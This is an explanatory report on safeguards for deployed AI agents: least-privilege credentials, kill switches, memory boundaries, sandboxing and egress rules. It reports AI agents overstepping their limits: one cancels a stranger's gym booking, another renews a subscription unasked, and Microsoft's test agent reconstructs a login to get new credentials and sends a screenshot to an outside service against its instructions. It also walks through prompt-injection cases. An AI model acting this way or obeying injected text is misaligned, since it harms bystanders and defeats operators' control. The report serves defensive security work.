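# Kill switches, least-privilege access and memory boundaries for deployed AI agents

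## What a deployed agent is and what the baseline safeguards are

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out with tools. On its own, the model only takes in text and produces more text. Tools, such as functions that search a mailbox, run code or issue a payment, let it act on real systems, often without a person approving each step. Security agencies and AI companies now advise organisations to limit what agents can do before relying on them. Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. A kill switch is a mechanism outside the agent that halts its work and removes its ability to act. A memory boundary is a rule, enforced outside the model, on what an agent may store for later sessions, who may read it and how long it is kept. Monitoring complements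 these safeguards by showing people when to step in.

### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that act for people by calling tools in a loop. For example, an online shop might run a refund agent that reads customer email, looks up orders, issues refunds and remembers customers. The shop is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent for its own purposes, and the company that supplies the model is the provider.

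A customer emails a shop to say that a kettle arrived broken. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles the context, the text available to the model when it chooses what to do. Here the context holds the shop's refund rules, a description of each tool, the customer's email and any notes from earlier dealings. The model then produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that requests the record for the order number in the email. The model cannot open the order database itself, so the harness runs the call. To do this, the harness presents a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves its holder may act in the order system. The harness then adds the returned record to the context.

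The model runs again on the longer text and proposes a refund of £38. The harness sends that request to the payment service with a second credential, and the confirmation returns by the same route. In the next turn, the model writes a reply to the customer. In a last turn, it may propose saving a note, perhaps that this customer prefers a refund to store credit. The note goes into persistent memory, which is information an agent stores and reads back in later sessions, and the harness will add it to the context when the customer next writes.

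In this example, the agent affects the outside world only by proposing actions that other software carries out. This helps security because that software can also reject them. But the payment service receives only an amount and a valid credential, not the email or the reasoning that led to the payment. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, starts from the problem that a credential may give access to a system without settling which actions the organisation has authorised there.

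### Prompt injection, confused deputies and blast radius

The model receives the shop's rules and the stranger's email in the same run of text. The email might also contain a line, in white letters on a white background, stating that a manager has approved a full refund on a second order. If the model treats that line as an instruction, even though nobody with authority gave it, the shop has suffered a prompt injection.

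Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking the typed text as data, so that the database cannot run it as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and it has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Developers can reduce the problem by training the model to favour some passages over others or by labelling untrusted ones, but David C thinks they may never be able to eliminate it as they can SQL injection.

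Christodorescu and colleagues point out a further difficulty, which is that agents are often useful because they take direction from what they read. A refund agent is right to follow a customer who writes "refund the second kettle only", or documentation that explains how to use a tool. An attack differs from these instructions in who supplied it and how far it changes the task, and current agents have little reliable information about who supplied an instruction.

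An older term from computer security, the confused deputy, describes a program with high access that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that access. The customer cannot issue refunds but the agent can, so a customer who misleads the agent by email can make it issue one. David C calls language models inherently confusable deputies and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call. The same post includes a rule from an exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A customer is entitled to ask about their own orders and to have money returned to the card that paid, so a refund agent limited to those actions while it handles that customer's email could still do most of its job.

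An agent's blast radius is the harm it could still do within all enforced limits. OpenAI distinguishes this from the reachable surface, which is everything the agent can read, change or contact. It also uses a third measure, the worst outcome the agent can complete before someone or something else must make an independent decision. Suppose a shop's payment service rejects any refund above £50 from the agent and accepts at most 200 a day, and an employee reviews the list each evening. An attacker with full control of the agent could then pay out £10,000 before the review. Without those limits, the attacker could empty the shop's account.

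It is harder to limit what information an agent discloses than how much money it spends. The shop could require an employee to approve each outgoing email, but the agent would still have read the customer records and might disclose them through another channel it is allowed to use. The shop can't make a disclosed home address private again, though it can sometimes recover a refund sent to the wrong card.

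### Harm without an attacker

A case from Australia shows that an agent can do damage without an attacker. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that a man's AI assistant had interfered with a gym's booking system. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the man had asked for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw and used it to book classes months beyond the system's normal limit. When the man then asked it to move him up a waitlist, it found that users could cancel each other's reservations and removed a stranger from the list.

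The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published a notice the following day. The agency observed that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. It classed the behaviour as specification gaming, in which a system achieves the stated objective by a shortcut that conflicts with what the person meant. It advised individuals to have a person review and approve an agent's actions, especially when other people or outside services are involved.

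That advice fits the facts better than a rule about access alone. The gym's booking system lacked the necessary check and would have let any customer's software do the same, so a narrower credential on the user's side might have changed little. A confirmation step before any action affecting another person would have let the user decide. The agency warns organisations that provide online services that agents may find and exploit such flaws at speed and scale.

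The refund agent could go wrong in the same way. If told to close complaints quickly, it might refund everyone who writes, since customers stop writing once they have their money back. It could also misread an order number. These two failures and the injected email have different causes, but they look the same at the payment service, which receives a well-formed request with a valid credential for a refund the shop does not owe. The £50 ceiling limits all three, while a filter that searches emails for hidden instructions can only help with the injection.

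An agent can stay under a spending ceiling and still act outside its task. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoicing isn't interrupted. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewal falls outside the task because it commits the company to a contract. An employee would probably have recognised this and asked. OpenAI's remedy is to require independent approval for new commitments and let routine invoices go through as before.

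The cause does matter to investigators. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, issued in October 2026 by the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, reserves the term "control incident" for significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. Under that definition, an injected refund is an action the attacker instructed, and the agencies do not treat the injection as the primary cause of a control incident. An agent that cancels a stranger's booking on its own initiative is much closer to the definition.

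### Why the model's quality does not remove the need

A baseline safeguard is a protection that every deployment should have, however good its model, and that is enforced by something other than the model. For example, a shop can write "never refund more than £50" into its agent's instructions, or it can set the payment service to reject larger refunds. Only the payment setting is a baseline safeguard, because it still applies when someone has tricked the model into ignoring its instructions.

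Christodorescu and colleagues frame the problem in terms of the trusted computing base, the part of a system on which its security rests. Traditionally, this is hardware and software that behave predictably. A language model in that role gives only statistical assurance. It might refuse a forbidden action 99 times in 100, but an attacker needs it to fail only once. They therefore prefer fixed checks around the model, though they doubt that anyone can build provable defences on such a component.

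Models are getting better at resisting prompt injection, and one might argue that the remaining case will soon be negligible. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that, in a general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with up to fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in a separate set of 129 scenarios for agents that operate a web browser.

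A tenfold difference between two leading models is a good reason to choose carefully, but not to drop the outer limits. An attacker can send a shop more than fifteen emails. The clean result on 129 scenarios is impressive, but it would occur about a quarter of the time even if one such scenario in a hundred were open to attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own tests of the model found few failures when an attack came directly through chat and more when it came through tools and outside content. Customer email reaches the refund agent by the second route. The software developer Willison (2026), commenting on 6,000 failed injection attempts, accepted that the training of frontier models is making these attacks much harder, but still advised against any production system in which one success could do irreversible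 damage.

The expected loss from an attack is roughly the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the damage it does. Better models reduce the chance, and limits outside the model reduce the damage. The shop can set only the damage limits itself, and they still apply when the provider replaces the model.

A harness can check calls from outside the model before running them, but OpenAI warns that a harness does not isolate anything by itself. It recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, which for refunds means in the payment service. A second model that reviews proposed actions may catch ambiguous cases, but OpenAI says this advisory check should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

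### What the published guidance asks for

Three documents from 2026 set out what operators should do. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May with CISA and the NSA from the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published a brief called *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* in June. OpenAI published its guide in August.

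| | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Minimum privileges for each task, a separate identity for each agent, never broad or unrestricted access | Only the actions and resources strictly necessary | Access and duration scoped to the task; an independent check before sending funds, changing records or contacting customers |
| Stopping | Live interruption during a task; pauses triggered by unusual behaviour; rollback | Checkpoints where a user can redirect the agent or take over | Halting the work and revoking the access behind it, as two operations; response drills |
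| Memory | One item on a list of things to monitor | Memory poisoning named as a key attack; no rules on what to store | Stored context isolated, reviewed and unable to redirect sensitive actions silently |
| Monitoring | Logs of all operations, anomaly detection, several independent monitors | Logging and verification in the harness | A record linking the person who started the task to the action and its result |

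The three agree on the main principle that untrusted text can influence the agent, so its limits should continue to work when that happens. The Frontier Model Forum recommends controls outside the agent's reasoning loop that nobody can override by manipulating the context. It also passes on a proposal that, in higher-risk uses, no single agent should combine private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside world. The refund agent as described has all of these, so the proposal would require the shop to remove or narrow one, for instance by letting the agent write only to the customer whose case it is handling.

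All three also call for a person to approve serious actions before an agent takes them. The agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is needed. The Forum is more doubtful about how well this works, because people who face constant requests may click through them, leaving only an illusion of oversight.

The documents differ on how much work to give agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A refund agent seems unlikely to qualify, since it moves money and reads customer records. OpenAI treats invoice processing as a normal use and expects companies to widen an agent's authority as evidence accumulates that the limits hold. This is partly because the agencies protect governments and critical infrastructure, while OpenAI sells the technology. A cautious shop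 might begin with an agent that drafts refunds for an employee to issue, then extend its access in stages. That would follow the agencies' advice on phased deployment, although the later stages would still be hard to reconcile with their advice on sensitive tasks.

The guidance is thinnest on memory. The agencies' document lists it as a component of an agent, a source of text that enters the context, and something to monitor, but doesn't cover who may write to it, how to keep one customer's notes from affecting another's case, or when to delete them. The Forum warns that a false premise in memory can keep shaping decisions long after its source has gone, but the remedies it lists are mostly ways to detect injected text and block unsafe links. OpenAI gives the subject one row in a table of things to test. An operator would therefore have to write its own rule on what its refund agent may remember.

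All of this is advice. The agencies call strong governance, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites", but their document ends with a disclaimer that the material is general and that they accept no responsibility for losses. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary, though they also call for least privilege and a means to block, contain or terminate an agent rapidly. They are written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which the text calls "super intelligence" agents, and the text says only that they may apply to deployers.

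### How the safeguards divide the work

Suppose an email crafted to manipulate the refund agent arrives overnight. Access limits reduce the harm by restricting how much the agent can pay out and whose records it can read, even when no employee is awake. Monitoring detects the attack, perhaps because forty refunds in an hour is far above the usual rate. An employee or an automatic rule then uses the kill switch to stop the agent. The switch has to both halt the task and revoke the agent's credentials because, as OpenAI points out, halting a task may leave a token valid in another service, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

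Stopping the agent does not recover money it has already paid or delete the notes it saved during the night. If one of those notes records the attacker's address as a trusted customer's, the harness will put that note back into the context when the shop restarts the agent in the morning. The memory boundary is meant to prevent this, either by keeping claims from a stranger's email out of memory or by letting the shop find and delete the note.

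## Limiting an agent's identity, credentials and permissions to its task

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from a mistake or accident. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

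Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles matter for agents. Under fail-safe defaults, an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually causes a refusal, which somebody soon reports. If the system instead relies on rules that forbid access, a mistake lets requests through and may go unnoticed. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the person's authority may have changed since.

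### Why agents strain the rule

Operating systems gradually applied least privilege to programs. On Unix, the sudo command gives an ordinary user higher access for a particular task. Phone apps must declare the permissions they want and ask the user for them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes similar declarations for agents' tools and finds current controls much cruder. One agent system, IronClaw, has just four permissions for its sandboxed tools.

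Companies applied the least-privilege rule less strictly to people. A customer service employee typically has access to every order, because no administrator could issue new permissions for each phone call. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this compromise is unnecessary for agents. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task.

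Limiting an agent's access to what its task requires is hard because the text of a task rarely lists its steps. A payroll program calls the same functions every month, so an administrator can list them. A refund agent may need the courier's tracking record for one complaint and a product manual for the next, and it can't tell which until it has read the email. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, observe that this flexibility makes agents valuable but also tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. Developers could instead estimate the access each task needs, but *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that these estimates can be too narrow or too broad.

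In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of the vendor Token Security, discussed the company's data on chatbots that can act through tools. Of these chatbots, 65% had never been used but still had working credentials. Hard-coded credentials, which are fixed keys written into the configuration, accounted for 51% of the chatbots' external actions. Apelblat said this was partly because a fixed key is the quickest way to get a demonstration working. The figures come from a company with an interest in the problem, but the unused chatbots are a clear failure of least privilege, because a program with no task needs no access.

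### A request from identity to expiry

The refund agent needs its own identity before the harness can look up the order for a broken kettle. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rejects using an employee's login because the agent would inherit all of that employee's access and the logs would not distinguish between them. Thakker's preferred arrangement depends on whether the agent serves the whole company or a single employee. An agent that sorts support tickets for the company runs under its own identity alone. An agent that changes servers for an engineer also has its own identity, but each request carries the engineer's identity too, and the agent can do only what both identities are permitted to do. The refund agent is more like the ticket-sorting agent.

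*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by employees of AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, gives each agent exactly one identifier and ties it to a cryptographic key so that other services can verify which agent is calling. The draft calls static API keys an antipattern because a service cannot tell from the key who is using it. It also forbids giving the model any credential, so an attacker cannot get the model to disclose one. By September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, had adopted the draft, but it was not yet a standard.

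A new agent has no credential it can use to request its first one. The platform that starts the agent can solve this by checking its software and environment, then issuing a starting credential. Surapani and colleagues advise keeping that credential separate from any authority to act, so that it does not end up granting access to everything.

Next, the shop's ticketing system creates a task. OpenAI describes the result as a token that is bound to the running agent and to whoever started the work, and that can state a permitted purpose and scope. In the kettle example, the scope might allow the agent to read order 4417, refund up to £50 on it and write to the customer who placed it, all within ten minutes.

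Someone must decide on that scope, but Kasselman and colleagues' draft does not cover how to translate a goal in ordinary language into a list of permissions. *The Agent Access Model*, by Silverlock at the network company Cloudflare, suggests that a person write a template once for each kind of task, with the details filled in for each new task. The shop's template would have a blank for the order number, which the ticketing system should fill from the customer's verified account. If the model copied the number from the email instead, a customer could choose which order the agent may refund. CapScope, a research system described in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), similarly derives the limit for the whole task from trusted input.

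The harness then exchanges the task token for a credential that works at one service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) sets out a standard procedure for this. The harness sends its token to an authorisation server and names the service and permissions it needs. It can add a token proving its own identity. If policy allows, the server returns a new token, usually with a stated lifetime, which is 60 seconds in one of the standard's examples.

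A single token requested for two permissions at two services grants both permissions at both services. If the harness asks for "read" and "write" at the order database and the payment service, the agent can write to the order database even though it doesn't need to. Separate tokens for each service avoid this. The exchange normally leaves the original token valid, so a thief who copied the task token could trade it for new credentials unless the server makes callers prove their identity.

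When the £38 refund request reaches the payment service, the service checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for it. It then checks that the refund falls within the token's scope. If the payment service consists of several smaller programs, Kasselman and colleagues recommend that they pass along a transaction token. This token is tied to details such as the amount, so someone who finds it in a log file cannot use it to request £380.

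Finally, the credential expires. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends lifetimes of 15 to 60 minutes, while Silverlock wants the credential to expire by the time the task ends. If the refund takes one minute, a thief could still use a 15-minute credential for another 14. Short lifetimes also achieve little if the agent's environment holds a refresh token, which obtains new credentials when old ones expire. In the Help Net Security interview, Thakker said this amounts to a long-lived secret.

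### Delegation and impersonation

The simplest way for an agent to act for a user is to present the user's token. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the receiving service cannot tell the agent from the user. Under delegation, the agent keeps a separate identity, and the token names both. Their standard puts the user in the "sub" (subject) field and the agent in the "act" (actor) field.

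Red Hat, a business software company, built a demonstration in which a delegated agent may do only what both the user and the agent may do:

effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

One of its fictional users, Bob, works in finance and administration and can open three of five documents. He delegates to a summarising agent that has access to finance and engineering, so the two share only finance access. When acting for Bob, the agent can open the financial report and a public summary, but not the administrative policies, which Bob can read on his own. If the agent had impersonated Bob, it could have opened all three.

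When one agent calls another, the standard can record earlier actors by nesting one "act" field inside another, but it requires services to ignore those earlier actors when deciding on access. Red Hat instead limits each request to what every party in the chain may do. This is safer, but its sample tokens reverse the standard's fields by making the agent the subject and the user the actor. In its example with two agents, a service that followed the standard strictly would ignore Alice, the user whose permissions should limit the request. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications don't define one consistent way to represent delegation relationships. An operator connecting agents from several vendors would need to test how each service interprets the tokens.

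Red Hat's demonstration also refuses any agent request not made on behalf of a user. That suits a personal assistant, but it would block a refund agent that answers customers overnight under its own identity. Such an agent's limits have to be based on its task.

### Five levels at which to narrow access

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which an operator can apply least privilege. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

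| Level | Possible rule for the refund agent | What could still go wrong with this rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The model has tools for order lookup, refunds and email, but none for changing prices | A refund of any size on any order |
| The call | The refund tool works only once the lookup has found a paid order | A refund on the wrong paid order |
| Arguments | The order must match the task, the amount must be £50 or less, and the money must go back to the card that paid | A refund the customer does not deserve |
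| Data returned | The lookup returns the item, price and delivery status, without the home address | Misuse of the remaining data |
| Delegation to sub-agents | A sub-agent that translates emails has no tools | A false translation |

Hiding tools is easy but imprecise, because the agent needs the refund tool and can still misuse it. Rules on a tool's arguments are more precise, but they require the shop to know what a proper refund looks like. Limits on the data a tool returns are easy to overlook because reading an order changes nothing, but if the order lookup leaves out the address, the agent can't leak it.

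Some research systems narrow access as the work proceeds. Surapani and colleagues describe AgenTRIM, which filters the available tools at each step, and PAuth, which derives precise limits from parts of a task written in ordinary language. They warn that a manipulated prompt could make PAuth set broader limits than the user intended, which is another reason to take the scope from trusted input.

Permissions that are harmless on their own can also become dangerous in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) says that reviewing permissions one at a time misses this problem. An assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts could infer a relationship that none of those sources reveals alone. OpenAI therefore recommends testing combinations, such as access to sensitive data together with a tool that sends messages outside the company.

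### A default-deny policy for the refund agent

A default-deny policy lists what the agent may do and refuses everything else. A simplified one for the refund agent could read:

```
permit lookup_order   when order = task.order
permit send_email     when recipient = task.customer
permit issue_refund   when order = task.order
                      and  amount > 0 and amount <= 50
                      and  destination = original_card
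forbid issue_refund   when already_refunded + amount > price_paid
```

The model supplies the order, amount, recipient and destination in its tool call. The ticketing system supplies the task's order and customer, and the payment records supply the price and the total already refunded. The policy must keep these two groups of values separate, because it would not limit the agent if it accepted the model's own statement of the task.

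Suppose the model proposes refunding £38 on order 4417 to the card the customer used. The task concerns order 4417, the customer paid £38 for the kettle, and the shop has refunded nothing so far. The "forbid" rule does not apply, because £0 plus £38 does not exceed the price. Every condition of the refund rule holds, so the harness sends the call to the payment service.

Suppose a hidden line in the email leads the model to propose £45 on order 5203. The amount is below the ceiling, but the order does not match the task, so no "permit" rule applies. The harness therefore refuses the call without anyone having to anticipate the hidden line or write a rule against it.

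This order of evaluation follows Cedar, a policy language that Amazon offers for controlling agents' tools. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that a matching "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. If the agent repeats its £38 refund, the second call still satisfies the refund rule, but it would bring the total to £76, so the harness refuses it. Cedar evaluates a rule using only the current request and the information supplied with it, so the running total has to be kept outside Cedar and passed in. Two simultaneous calls could also both be checked against a total of zero, so the payment service should check the total and issue the refund as a single step.

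Even a short policy can contain mistakes. In one AWS example, the stated requirement is refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. This is the harmless kind of error that Saltzer and Schroeder expected from a system that refuses by default. AWS's sample code tests a refund policy with a request for 750, which the policy should refuse. Operators would do well to test the exact limit too, especially if software translated the rule from an English sentence.

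The policy can't verify that the kettle is broken, so a customer who lies about it will get £38 if the agent believes them, just as they might from an employee.

### How AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft apply these limits

AWS divides the limits among several identities. The service role, the identity under which the agent runs on Amazon's systems, sets the broad limits. The shop could give that role access only to its order and refund functions. Temporary credentials with a narrower policy set the limits for a single operation. If the agent acts for a user, the request includes the user's identity, and the resource checks that person's permissions as well.

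A permission boundary caps a role's access, even if somebody changes the role's own policy. Without it, an agent able to edit policies could raise its own privileges. The gateway through which agents reach their tools needs similar attention, because it runs under a single role with enough access for every tool behind it. If a shop put refunds and payroll behind the same gateway, that role could reach both, and the shop would depend on the narrower limits to keep them apart.

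Surapani and colleagues conclude that the permission systems of the large cloud platforms can restrict which kinds of tools an agent uses but do not connect a call to the task that justifies it. A Cedar rule can partly close that gap by checking an order number or an amount, but the operator still has to supply the task's details.

Cloudflare's model sets a limit on permissions for each task. When a task begins, software takes the approved template and removes anything that the agent service, or the person or system starting the task, is not allowed to do. It then applies the data owner's rules. The harness checks each complete request against the resulting limit and sends exactly the version it checked, so nothing can alter the request in between. The harness also holds a cryptographic key that the task's credential needs to work, so a stolen credential is useless by itself.

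Silverlock adds a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions once the agent obtains protected data. In one example, a finance agent fetches a settlement report from a payment processor and compares it with two ledgers. At first it may also open support cases with the processor. When the report arrives, the harness withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has removed the agent's access to the processor and its support desk. The agent then reads a ledger entry containing an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The harness blocks the attempt, even though the agent's original permissions allowed support cases. The agent can still post a summary to the finance team in a fixed format without free text.

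A refund agent could work the same way, losing the ability to write to anyone but the customer once it has opened that customer's record. Some legitimate work will fail as a result. For example, an agent that learns from the record that it must contact the courier would need a new task. Silverlock presents the model as a reference architecture and reports no trial of it. He also leaves open how to handle an agent that serves two people with different permissions. If Alice may see revenue data and Bob may not, the agent could answer Bob from something it read for Alice. Restricting the agent to what both may see would prevent the leak but make it less useful to Alice.

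Microsoft changed how it handles credentials after an early test of its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs problems in cloud systems. During the test, the agent's short-lived token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, expired. With no attacker involved, the agent read the harness's source code, reconstructed the login procedure, prompted a researcher to complete it and saved the new tokens for reuse. The incident shows that an agent can obtain credentials the system didn't give it, which qualifies the argument in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that no one can misuse a credential the system withheld.

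Microsoft moved the harness out of the agent's reach and now gives the agent's tools an opaque handle in place of a credential. When the agent runs a command to upload code, the command requests a login as usual and receives a handle. It sends the handle with its request to a proxy outside the agent's sandbox. The proxy checks that the handle is unused and belongs to this tool call, destination and operation. If these checks pass, the proxy attaches a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request. The real credential never enters the sandbox or the model's context, so the agent cannot save or disclose it.

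The proxy now holds considerable power. Thakker told Help Net Security that a proxy which attaches credentials to whatever the agent sends is "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". Microsoft's checks on destination and operation are meant to prevent this, but they don't ensure that a permitted operation is wise. An agent with a valid handle for uploading code can still upload bad code.

The designs differ most clearly in what a thief could gain. A stolen AWS session credential may work until it expires, although the operator can restrict it to an approved network. A stolen Cloudflare credential is useless without the harness's key, and Microsoft's sandbox contains no real credential to steal. AWS's narrow transaction policies and Cloudflare's shrinking permission ceiling are the useful protections against an agent that misuses its legitimate access. An operator could combine these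 protections with Microsoft's handles.

### Checking every call and preventing wider access

A model chooses each call after reading the result of the last one, so approval at the start of a task does little to ensure that the later steps are appropriate. The facts can also change during the task, as when an employee refunds the kettle by hand while the agent is still reading the complaint. Surapani and colleagues note that a call that is valid as a task's first step may be invalid as its fiftieth.

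They also describe a trade-off in where to place the check. Software near the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while the service that performs the action can enforce a limit firmly but may receive little beyond a credential and an amount. The shop should therefore check the order in the harness and the amount again in the payment service. Microsoft found that when an action was blocked in one tool, its agent could sometimes carry it out through another channel that avoided the check. It also found that a connected tool server could offer more than it had when it was approved, and that the protocol between the agent and the server had no way to detect the change.

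Some tasks need more access than expected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for explicit authorisation in such cases, and OpenAI recommends pausing the task to request it. The agent must not be able to approve its own request. Kasselman and colleagues add that a user's click on a confirmation box in the agent's interface isn't enough, and that the authorisation server must issue the new permission.

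Well-meaning staff can undermine this rule by adding permissions whenever an agent reports an access error, without asking whether the request was legitimate. AWS lists this as a common mistake. Silverlock proposes using activity records to suggest changes to a template, removing permissions that many successful runs never used and considering new ones where refusals caused legitimate work to fail. A person decides whether to make each change, and it applies only to later tasks. Repeated refusals alone are weak evidence that an agent needs a permission, since an attacker can keep attempting a forbidden action until it looks routine.

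Sub-agents need the same restriction. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) holds that an agent delegating part of its work must pass on only the access that part requires. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise invoices. It reads an email requesting payment and passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid payment credential, so it pays. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, CapScope prevents such transfers by assigning each agent its permissions outside the models' context and checking every call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

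A sub-agent with narrow permissions can still return untrustworthy output. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* treats any channel between two agents as running both ways, because the agent that delegates work also reads the result. For example, a translation sub-agent with no tools could return a supposed translation containing an instruction to refund order 5203. If the refund agent followed it, the rule limiting refunds to the task's order would have to block the payment.

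## Isolating the agent's runtime and requiring approval for serious actions

Rules on individual tools work because each of the refund agent's tools does one narrow thing, but a tool that runs code can bypass those rules. The shop's policy might permit a tool called `run_code` so the agent can write and run short Python programs, perhaps to search a courier's delivery spreadsheets for a missing kettle. Those programs can use whatever files, network connections and keys their machine gives them. If one of those keys works at the payment service, a program could issue a refund without calling the refund tool. The harness would then never compare the order with the task, and only the limits inside the payment service would still apply.

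Christodorescu and colleagues warn that a policy enforced only at the tool call can leave gaps. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on six months of tests by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The team regards arbitrary code execution as the highest-impact risk in an agent that an attacker can reach. It found that lists of approved commands give limited protection, because an ordinary command that installs a package also runs whatever code the package contains, so the operator has to restrict the environment where the code runs.

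### Separating the harness from the code

Microsoft first ran its Azure SRE Agent with the harness, the model's code, the tools and the credentials all on one machine. This layout came from coding assistants, where a developer is usually watching. It let the agent obtain its own GitHub credential, as described earlier. In another case, the agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert but had no tool for reading images, so it sent the picture to a free text-recognition service on the public internet and used the answer. Its network connection allowed the upload even though its instructions prohibited it. This was only a test image, but a customer's screenshot could have gone to an unvetted company the same way.

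Microsoft concluded that better checks on the same machine would not have been enough, since code running beside a check can read, change or stop it. The redesign keeps the harness in a trusted runtime and gives each agent a small virtual machine for its tools and the code the model writes. A narrow interface connects the two. Inside the virtual machine, the agent can still inspect files, start processes and install packages, but it can't read or alter the systems that issue credentials and enforce policy. This separation, along with the single-use handles that replaced real credentials, addresses the first failure. A network boundary outside the model's control addresses the second by blocking requests to any destination not on an approved list, including attempts to upload a screenshot.

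Separating an agent's control logic from the environment where it runs code can also make the agent more reliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK with new sandbox support for safer AI agents* reports that OpenAI's developer kit now separates the two, so an agent can resume in a fresh environment if the old one breaks. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the whole agent loop of Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work, originally ran inside a virtual machine, and the product became unusable whenever that machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop outside and left code execution inside, where the file and network limits still apply.

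### Files, network and secrets

A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. The program that searches the courier's spreadsheets needs one folder. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* requires blocking the agent from writing to files outside its workspace and to configuration files anywhere. Programs outside the sandbox may act on configuration files, so an agent's changes to them could take effect where no limits apply. The guidance only recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, but a shop with customer records on the same machine would need that too.

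Limits on an agent's file access and egress (network traffic leaving its environment) depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out sensitive files, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

An internal exercise at Anthropic shows why egress rules matter even with a good model. A researcher tricked an employee into giving a coding agent a prompt containing instructions to send credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. An egress rule would have blocked the transfer regardless of who requested it.

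The usual rule is an allowlist, which blocks all outbound traffic except to listed addresses. But a listed address may offer more functions than the operator intended to allow. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's servers, and an outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account there. The software enforcing the list had checked only the destination. Anthropic now describes each entry as granting access to every function reachable at that address, and it accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. GitLab, which hosts code and runs agents on it, adds that an agent that takes over a listed service can also reach whatever that service can reach.

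Secrets should stay outside the sandbox even when the egress rules are strict. When the network blocked direct theft, NVIDIA's testers could often persuade an agent to reveal credentials in the chat. Tools can also return secrets as ordinary data, such as a password in a configuration file. Microsoft is piloting software that removes recognised secrets from tool output before the model reads it.

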